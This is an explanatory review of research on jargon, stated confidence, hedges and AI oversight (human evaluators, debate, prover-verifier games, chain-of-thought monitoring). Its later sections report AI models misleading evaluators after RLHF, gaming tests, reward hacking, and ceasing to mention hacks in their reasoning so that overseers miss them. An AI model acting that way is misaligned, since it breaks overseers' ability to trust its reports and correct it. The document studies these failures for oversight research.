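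| Explanation | Satisfaction without jargon | With jargon added | With jargon replacing other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | 3.49 | 3.21 |
| In between | 3.91 | 3.89 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 4.40 | 4.32 | 4.01 |

Without jargon, complete explanations scored about 1.6 points higher than circular ones. With jargon, the difference was about 0.8 points, whether the jargon was added or substituted. Different people rated the circular and complete explanations in these experiments, but the difference also shrank when Cruz and Lombrozo tested both kinds in a single experiment.

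The researchers think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. For example, someone reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer through "changes in base excision repair mechanisms". The reader doesn't know what these mechanisms are but assumes they explain how the candles cause cancer. Made-up terms such as "dryholysis" (in place of "hydrolysis") had the same effect, so readers can't have been learning anything from the jargon.

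Jargon therefore seems well worth removing. Readers given explanations without it were better at telling real ones from empty ones, not just more suspicious of both. But the editor has to leave any gap in the explanation visible. If a model is asked to put a circular explanation in plain language and invents the missing step, the result will look complete and may be wrong.

Jargon can benefit readers by making them more willing to defer to experts, as it did in some of the experiments. Cruz and Lombrozo consider such deference sensible for readers who can't judge the science themselves.

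Readers can also protect themselves without any change to the text. When Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to explain a phenomenon in their own words and then rate the original explanation again, the advantage of jargon fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Trying to answer a follow-up question reduced it from about 1.0 to 0.5. Chatbot users could likewise try to restate an answer before they rely on it.

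### Which readers catch more errors

Whether plain wording helps readers catch errors should depend on what they know and what they do when they are unsure. Suppose someone who has had diabetes for years reads 20 false answers about it. This person would catch 16 of the errors if the answers were in plain words, but only eight if they were in technical wording, because they would understand only half of the answers.

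The second person has just received the diagnosis and can't recognize any of the errors, but sometimes asks a doctor, who always can. If this person asks the doctor about 10 of the wrong answers when the wording is technical, but only six when it is plain, plain wording leaves four more errors undetected.

Researchers have tested parts of this story. Plain summaries do improve understanding, and the experiments on jargon show that people can spot an empty explanation more easily in everyday words. But noticing that an explanation is circular takes no knowledge of the subject, while noticing a wrong drug dose does. (A later section covers attempts to train models to write solutions that are easier to check.)

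The second person's loss is less certain. Scharrer and colleagues asked people whether they wanted an expert's help, but didn't measure whether they sought it. In the experiment with animated videos, students were about equally interested in learning more after the plain and technical versions (4.18 and 4.02 on a seven-point scale). In an earlier experiment with written summaries, Kerwer and colleagues found that people were keener to read the full study after a plain-language summary.

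None of these experiments counted the factual errors that knowledgeable and uninformed readers caught in plain and technical versions of the same answers. The climate experiment comes closest, because its students already held a correct belief about the subject. They rated authors who blamed human activity more credible than authors who blamed natural causes, by 2.14 points when the texts were easy and by 0.93 points when they were difficult. Easy wording reduced the students' wish to consult an expert only when the claim was right.

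But the students may have been checking the texts against their beliefs without evaluating the arguments. If so, easy wording would have the opposite effect on people who wrongly believe that climate change is natural. They would find the mistaken authors more credible and feel less need to ask an expert about the false claims.

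## Replacing lost cues with stated confidence

A developer could replace some of the cues lost with persuasive style by adding the model's confidence to the stripped answer, for example "60% likely to be correct". This would challenge the argument against stripping, which depends on those cues being irreplaceable. The confidence figure comes from the model itself, whereas a neutral rewrite works only from the finished text, so the figure can give readers information that the original wording didn't contain. It also wouldn't need to be very accurate to improve on the unprompted hedges that Sadi and colleagues counted, which had an AUROC of only 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

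### How much of a model's confidence reaches its readers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to GPT-4o-mini. For multiple-choice questions, they measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

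The models then explained their answers in their usual style. Each of 122 people read 40 explanations, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

Steyvers and colleagues looked for two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the readers' confidence match the actual rate of correct answers. They measured each match with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that is right:

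ECE = Σ (group size / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

If a reader gives each of 50 answers a 90% chance of being right and 30 of them (60%) are right, the error for that group is 0.30. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and the discrimination gap is the difference between the AUROC of the model's confidence and that of the readers' confidence.

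| | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o-mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o-mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

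With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence separated them fairly well. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the experiment used unusually many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o-mini answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 that readers saw, so a reader who expected 85% accuracy would have been right about the model in general but too trusting in the experiment. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were worse than the models' confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, and that gap matters more for finding errors.

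A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than in those with short ones (24 to 34 words), and least confident when they saw only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). Cutting the explanations would therefore not have made these readers worse at judging the answers, but most of them knew little about the subjects, and an expert might find the mistake in a long explanation.

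### Matching the wording to the confidence

The explanations in the second experiment began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where it happened to match. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations only if the model's confidence was 65% or lower. Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, as the last column of the table shows.

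This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was about 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used a chatbot with dependable hedges, so the estimate also leaves out the possibility that people who did might learn to rely on them more.

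The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content too. For example, GPT-3.5 answered a physics question correctly but gave a different answer at the end of its short "not sure" explanation. In a further experiment, the models only reworded their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar. An editor who knows the model's confidence can apparently help readers just by rewording an explanation to convey it, whereas stripping removes such cues.

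Matched wording improved people's judgment, but not their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where they also picked an answer themselves. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong helps mainly people who can look it up, ask someone or put off the decision.

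All three models are now old, and current ones may be better or worse at judging their own answers. People's reactions to "I am not sure" have probably changed less.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Neutral prose usually avoids the first person, so a neutral rewrite might turn "I'm not sure, but" into "It's not clear, but". Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared these two kinds of hedge in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two groups of participants, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. All participants could search the web.

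| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong, the figures imply that these hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers from roughly 67% to 52% without lowering acceptance of right ones. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. But the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so this is only weak evidence that first-person hedges work better. The only significant difference between them was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system, which gives a company a commercial reason to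 prefer impersonal ones.

Kim and colleagues assigned these hedges at random, so they were as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. The hedges still seem to have helped, by making people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Their accuracy was about the same on both, and higher than in the group that saw no hedges, which suggests that the hedges made them warier of the system as a whole. This wariness helped them tell right answers from wrong ones because they could look things up. With a chatbot that is seldom wrong, the same wariness would take more time and catch fewer errors.

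Readers also respond differently to phrases that seem nearly identical. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, but on those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" only 52% of the time. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Swapping one mild hedge for another may therefore change how many readers accept the answer.

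### Scores, highlights and disclaimers

Stating confidence as a number avoids the ambiguity of words, but people may not use the number well. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of showing uncertainty on 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The d′ scores in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

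| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Highlighting, which should act as a warning, made people accept more answers overall, both right and wrong. The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of answers instead of 56%, and did fewer web searches. A confidence display can therefore discourage the checking that would make up for lost cues.

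The displays may have failed because the scores were poor guides to correctness. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers for the quality of their scores, and they balanced the questions by correctness and level of uncertainty. If the balance was complete, high uncertainty was as common on right answers as on wrong ones. The experiment shows how people respond to such displays, but it can't show how much a good score would help.

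In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt tested the effects of reliability information and human-like wording by showing 606 Dutch adults a two-minute video in which an emergency worker questioned a chatbot about a fire. Some viewers were told beforehand that the chatbot was about 75% reliable, and some of these also saw its statements color-coded by certainty. Neither the reliability information nor the human-like wording significantly changed viewers' trust or what they chose to do next.

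One reason may be that viewers already expected the chatbot's reliability to be close to 75%. Those given no reliability information guessed about 69% on average, and those given the figure made similar estimates. The human-like chatbot also seemed only slightly more human than the machine-like one (3.09 compared with 2.86 on a five-point scale), and watching a video is less involving than using a chatbot.

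Kellij and Kerstholt found that viewers remembered slightly more of what the machine-like chatbot said, perhaps because it used fewer words. When the chatbot sounded human, viewers who got reliability information remembered less than those who didn't, scoring about 5.0 or 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.6. With the machine-like chatbot, the information made no significant difference to memory. If this holds up, confidence information may work better with plain wording than with chatty wording.

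A general disclaimer is the easiest display to add and probably the least useful. In a German experiment, 508 adults read a chatbot's accurate answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen, some of them after a warning that its data sources were unknown and its information might be poor. The warning did not significantly affect how credible they found the answers or how trustworthy they found the chatbot. More than half of the participants wrongly answered a question about what they had been told about the data sources, but the results were similar when they were excluded. The warning icon that Liao and Sundar tested on false health advice also did not lower trust.

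A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't show people which ones to doubt, even if they notice it. Sources can help. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. An editor stripping persuasive style can keep the sources, but removing inconsistencies would also remove that accidental cue.

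### When a number is worse than none

All these displays work only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose a tourist asks whether a museum is open on Mondays, and the stripped answer is "The museum is open on Mondays." The chatbot is right 60% of the time on questions like this. A wasted trip would take 50 minutes, and phoning the museum takes 15. A tourist who goes without phoning wastes 20 minutes on average, so the tourist should phone. Phoning is worthwhile whenever the chance that the answer is right is below 70%.

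If the chatbot doesn't say how confident it is, the tourist must guess how reliable the answer is. A cautious tourist guesses 65% and phones first, while a trusting one guesses 80% and goes without phoning. Now suppose both believe whatever confidence figure the chatbot gives.

| Figure attached | Cautious tourist | Trusting tourist |
|---|---|---|
| None | Phones, loses 15 minutes | Goes, loses 20 minutes on average |
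| Calibrated 60% | Phones, loses 15 minutes | Phones, loses 15 minutes |
| Miscalibrated 95% | Goes, loses 20 minutes on average | Goes, loses 20 minutes on average |

The calibrated figure helps only the trusting tourist, while the miscalibrated one hurts only the cautious tourist, because the trusting one would have gone anyway. The false 95% is itself a form of persuasive style, and an inflated figure like this is worse than none when it leads someone to skip a check they would otherwise have made. A smaller exaggeration, from 60% to 68%, would do no harm here because both tourists would still phone.

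Calibration alone isn't enough for someone who has to choose which answers to check. Suppose a guidebook editor has 100 chatbot answers, 60 of them right, and time to check 40 by phone. If the chatbot states 60% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the editor can only pick at random and will find 16 errors on average. If it instead states 95% for the right answers and 85% for the wrong ones, the editor can find all 40 errors by checking the lowest figures first, even though the chatbot is badly calibrated.

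### Whether current models know when they are right

Models released in 2026 vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six of them answer questions about invented financial documents and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to name the author of a text. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of ChatGPT estimate its chances of solving open problems in geometry and then try to solve them.

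| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents (answers stated at 90 or more) | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 81% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Open problems in geometry | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The automatic grading in the financial test marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which probably made the models look more overconfident than they were. In the geometry test, ChatGPT attempted only problems it had given itself at least a 50% chance of solving, so the result doesn't cover problems it considered too hard. A calibrated model would still have solved about 62% of the problems it attempted.

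How much a reader should adjust a model's stated confidence depends on the task and the model. A reader who knew that GPT-5.6-sol's 98% meant about 81% on financial documents could correct for it there, but the same correction would be much too small for geometry, where a closely related model was far more overconfident. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the calibration error was about 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 but 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

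Some models also state confidence levels that don't separate their right answers from their wrong ones. When GPT-5.6-sol was given only the relevant financial documents, it stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, which is little help to a user choosing which to check. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged writers' ages, and for five of them confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when they were wrong.

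*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examines the claims in biographies one at a time and finds the opposite pattern. Average confidence was 0.92 for claims the evidence supported and 0.83 for claims it contradicted, with an AUROC of 0.88. Checking the claims with the lowest confidence first would work well, but a reader who saw 83% beside a single false claim would probably believe it. Only five of the claims were false, so these figures are more an example than a reliable estimate.

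Part of the problem may be that models are more confident in an answer when it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in its own answers with its confidence in the same answers when a user supplies them. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the user supplied them and as high as 60% when the model did. Developers might therefore get more accurate confidence figures by presenting an answer to the model as if someone else had written it.

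### From a probability to a phrase

Even a good estimate can lose accuracy when a model puts it into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. The same 60% chance of flooding is a more certain prediction if all 100 estimates are close to 60% than if they are widely scattered.

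Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether their stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood. Compared with what experts take the phrases to mean, GPT-5.4 was off by about 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41. All nine models tended to overstate how likely events were, though GPT-5.4 only slightly.

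GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the numbers. Measuring the spread another way raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57, still far below its score for likelihood. Giving the models ready-made summary figures instead of raw estimates didn't help, so they seem to struggle with choosing the words. Most of the nine models were small, and all were describing numbers from elsewhere, not their own confidence. Still, a developer who already has a calibrated estimate, such as 60%, has good reason to display the number itself.

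Rewriting an answer in a neutral style may also change the confidence a model states in it, even if the claim stays the same. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a model's stated confidence in a correct answer depends partly on how the answer is written. The model gave correct answers only about 6 percentage points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answers to the same questions.

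## Reviewers and judges whose job is to catch errors

Ordinary users mostly want an answer they can act on, but an overseer, a person or AI model that checks another model's output, has to determine whether the answer is wrong. Overseers often have only a few minutes for each output, and they may earn more for correct judgments. Their mistakes can spread, because developers use such judgments to train models.

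Stripping persuasive style could help a reviewer who has three minutes to check a long answer, because it removes compliments and padding. It could also hinder a reviewer who has to choose which of many answers to check, because it removes hedges, which are a weak but real guide to where the errors are.

### Checking against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that training on approval makes overseers' work harder. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and they could run it.

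Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model built for this task and once with one built from chatbot users' general preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with tests like these. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Share of all judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
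|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their outputs, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the order of the table. An extra approval adds a mistake if the output is wrong and removes one if it is right, so we can work out from the figures which outputs gained the approvals. If accuracy had stayed exactly the same, approvals of wrong outputs would have risen by 10.8, 8.4 and 14.4 points, while approvals of right ones would have changed by −4.8, 1.0 and about 0. The evaluators therefore became worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, not just readier to accept everything.

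The programmers put as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

Much of the harm came from content, which a neutral rewrite would leave in place. In one example, both versions of the reading model defended the same wrong answer about scientific publishing, and both used the words "I think". The earlier version gave a vague argument, while the trained one added invented quotations full of economic statistics, which led an evaluator to agree with it. Removing the persuasive style might have made those statistics look more like an encyclopedia entry.

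Training also removed some useful cues. The earlier model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made its errors easy to spot. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent.

In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, the small named parts that make a program easier to follow. The evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. The evaluators needed clear structure, which has little to do with whether the wording is warm or flat.

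The models were small even by 2024 standards, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the reward does seem to be why they misled evaluators, because models trained on true correctness did so far less often.

### Errors in textbook prose

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers also missed errors in answers from ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5. The researchers asked it 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. About 52% of the answers contained incorrect information. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones, and failed to identify 39% of the incorrect answers.

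Seven of the twelve participants said that ChatGPT's clear, comprehensive explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with only twelve participants, they could easily have failed to detect one.

ChatGPT's wording was already close to neutral prose in some ways. In a comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, it wrote more formally than people did and used fewer tentative words. People used phrases such as "I guess" and more often warned about the side effects of a solution. But ChatGPT was more upbeat, and sometimes wrote that something would "certainly" fix the problem. A neutral rewrite would remove that promise but keep the textbook style, which helped make the programmers less wary.

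All twelve programmers tested code from at least one answer, and many looked up unfamiliar terms. They often missed errors when checking an answer would have taken a lot of work, such as running a program in a full development environment or reading long documentation. An easy way to run the code would probably have helped them more than any change of tone.

### Length and references as signs of quality

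*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface form as tasks became denser. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds. The first round had ten questions about real events, the second seven everyday problems, and the third six questions designed to mislead the chatbots, some about things that did not exist.

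The evaluators tended to treat long answers with many references as good, even when the references were irrelevant or unreliable. When asked about the rights of delayed bus passengers, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the extra length did not improve Gemini's answer. One evaluator complained that a clear and complete answer was too brief. In the third round, Gemini correctly said that a supposed UNESCO charter did not exist, but still listed changes UNESCO had made in the field. No evaluator reported this as a problem.

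This is weak evidence about how overseers behave in general. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and both the tasks and the evaluation forms changed between rounds. The evaluators' growing reliance on surface form could have come from denser tasks, fatigue or the new evaluation forms.

If the pattern is real, removing warmth would not fix it, because encyclopedic prose also has structure and references. Cutting answers to a fixed length would stop overseers from rewarding length, but it might lead them to reject good answers as incomplete.

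### The missing comparison

None of these three studies changed only the wording of an error, so they can't show whether neutral prose would have helped. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that persuasive wording can raise the scores AI judges give the same wrong math solutions, and that telling the judges to ignore it did not reliably help. No study discussed here has shown human overseers the same errors with and without persuasive style.

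Researchers could start with outputs like those in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. They could rewrite the right and wrong arguments from both versions of the model in neutral prose, then give them to new evaluators with the same three-minute limit. If people still accepted about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, its wording was not the problem. If the figure fell to about 41% and people accepted as many right answers as before, stripping the style would have undone the harm from training. The experiment should also include ordinary mistakes with their original hedges.

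### Two advocates and a judge

In debate, two equally capable AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. Supporters hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose when the other side is trying to win.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with advice from a single model. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. The judges could ask questions in both kinds of session.

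Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, but accuracy with a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published counts show why the single adviser did not help.

| Judges who agreed with the adviser's position | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before hearing the adviser | 62% | 39% |
| After hearing the adviser | 84% | 63% |

The adviser raised agreement about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. Discrimination (d′) rose only slightly, from about 0.58 to 0.67. Like warmth in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, a single adviser seems mainly to have made people more willing to agree.

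A debate prevents this, because a judge who accepts one side has to reject the other. But debate judges also saw evidence for both answers, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra information rather than the contest.

In a debate, style can sway the judge only when the two sides differ in it. If both sound equally confident, for example, neither gains an advantage from confidence. Flattening both sides' style would remove such differences. This would have helped many judges of the detective-story debates described earlier, where using rhetoric made a side more likely to win.

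Stripping persuasive style would hurt judges if differences in style helped them tell which debater was right. Suppose the debater defending the false answer hedges in 30% of debates and the honest debater in 10%, independently of each other. A judge who sides with the only debater who doesn't hedge, and otherwise tosses a coin, is right 60% of the time. With the hedges removed, the same judge is right 50% of the time. But an honest debater may hedge more, because the truth often needs qualifying. If the two rates were reversed, the judge would be right only 40% of the time, and removing the hedges would raise that to 50%.

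Judges of debates stripped of persuasive style would still have the evidence and could see whether one side had answered the other's objections. But they might miss signs of reluctance that the original wording could reveal, since models trained to be truthful may argue half-heartedly for a false answer. The next study shows how easily an experiment can remove these signs.

### Human and AI judges

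In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They worried that debaters might use ambiguous language to drift toward the same position, so they required each to stick to a consistent line of argument. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

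| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

Debate helped people, but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. Most AI judges showed no comparable gain. The two in the table had much less room to improve because they already got about 85% right. That can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

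When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method they tried for combining AI judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy.

Neither study of debate varied the style of the arguments. Rahman and colleagues screened out claims whose wording might reveal whether they were true. Their results therefore suggest that debate can help people without that cue, but do not show whether judges also used the debaters' wording.

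### Training models to be easy to check

Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with grade-school math problems. When they first rewarded a model only for correct final answers, it became more accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate.

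The alternative is a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores how convincing they are. The ideal outcome has two properties. The first, completeness, means that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. The second, soundness, means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it. Real models can only approximate this, so Kirchner and colleagues trained them in rounds:

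1. They train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from earlier provers.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" and give a correct solution, or "sneaky" and give a convincing wrong one.
3. They reward the prover for solutions that fit its role and convince the verifier.
4. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat the process.

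In the version that worked best, the reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for its batch. If V′ is positive, the prover gets V′ for a solution that fits its role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the prover gets −1 either way.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people got better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to check as those of the starting model, and more of them were correct. But it was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap known as the legibility tax. The sneaky prover's errors also became harder for people to spot, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

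One failed variant rewarded the prover only when its solution fitted its role, and the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the prover came to write in a different style for each role, so the verifier could tell the roles apart without checking the math. A human overseer who learns to recognize a model's bad answers by their tone could develop the same weakness.

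A legible solution includes the steps a checker needs, so a neutral rewrite won't reliably make a solution legible if steps are missing. To avoid the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the model's reasoning from the proof it shows to checkers, so that the model could reason in whatever way works best and then write a clear proof.

Later researchers have used debate to train models as well as to judge their answers. Carro and colleagues describe two examples from 2026. Wells and colleagues improved a model's mathematical reasoning by having a weaker model judge debates, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than a standard method based on AI feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

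### When the model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and overseers can read it to see how a model reached its result. The reasoning may be chatty or full of second thoughts, but it isn't written to persuade anyone. Suppose a model asked to fix a program writes, "The tests only use two inputs, so I'll just return the expected values for those." A neutral summary might read, "The program now returns the expected values." The summary is true, but an overseer who reads only that won't know that the model cheated.

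Training can remove a model's admissions of reward hacking without stopping the hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

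If the 26% is a good guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who looked only for hacking words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. But Google also looked at a comparable run after the reasoning had been hidden from the grading. The model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout that run, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

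Penalizing only a model's final answers may still change its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which models were penalized for mentioning in their final answers that they had cheated. The models then stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too. These experiments weren't meant to make prose neutral, but penalizing expressions of doubt in answers could similarly lead a model to stop expressing doubt in its reasoning while being wrong just as often.

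### Keeping the original for auditors

Training a model not to show signs of possible error, such as hedges, is therefore riskier for overseers than editing them out of a copy, because it leaves no hedged version for anyone to consult. If a second model removes the hedges from a finished answer instead, the developer can show users the neutral copy and keep the original, along with any written reasoning, for auditors.

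Auditors could use the originals to check the rewriting as well as the answers. For example, they could compare a sample of originals with their neutral copies and count how often "may cause" became "causes". They could also see which anecdotes and other details the rewriting had cut.

Developers could also use neutral copies in training, by showing raters only the copies and using their choices to reward the originals. If the rewriting removes all differences in warmth and confidence, a more charming original earns no extra reward, and an honest hedge isn't penalized. The hedges in the originals could then stay informative for auditors. No study discussed here has tested this, and it would not stop a model from learning to invent statistics, because those would survive the rewriting.

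Keeping originals would require developers to store more private conversations, and auditors who read the originals could be swayed by the same wording that users were spared. To guard against this, auditors could judge the neutral copy first, record a verdict and then read the original. If the developer randomly assigned half of the auditors to start with the original instead, the first verdicts from both groups would also provide the missing comparison between errors in styled and stripped text.
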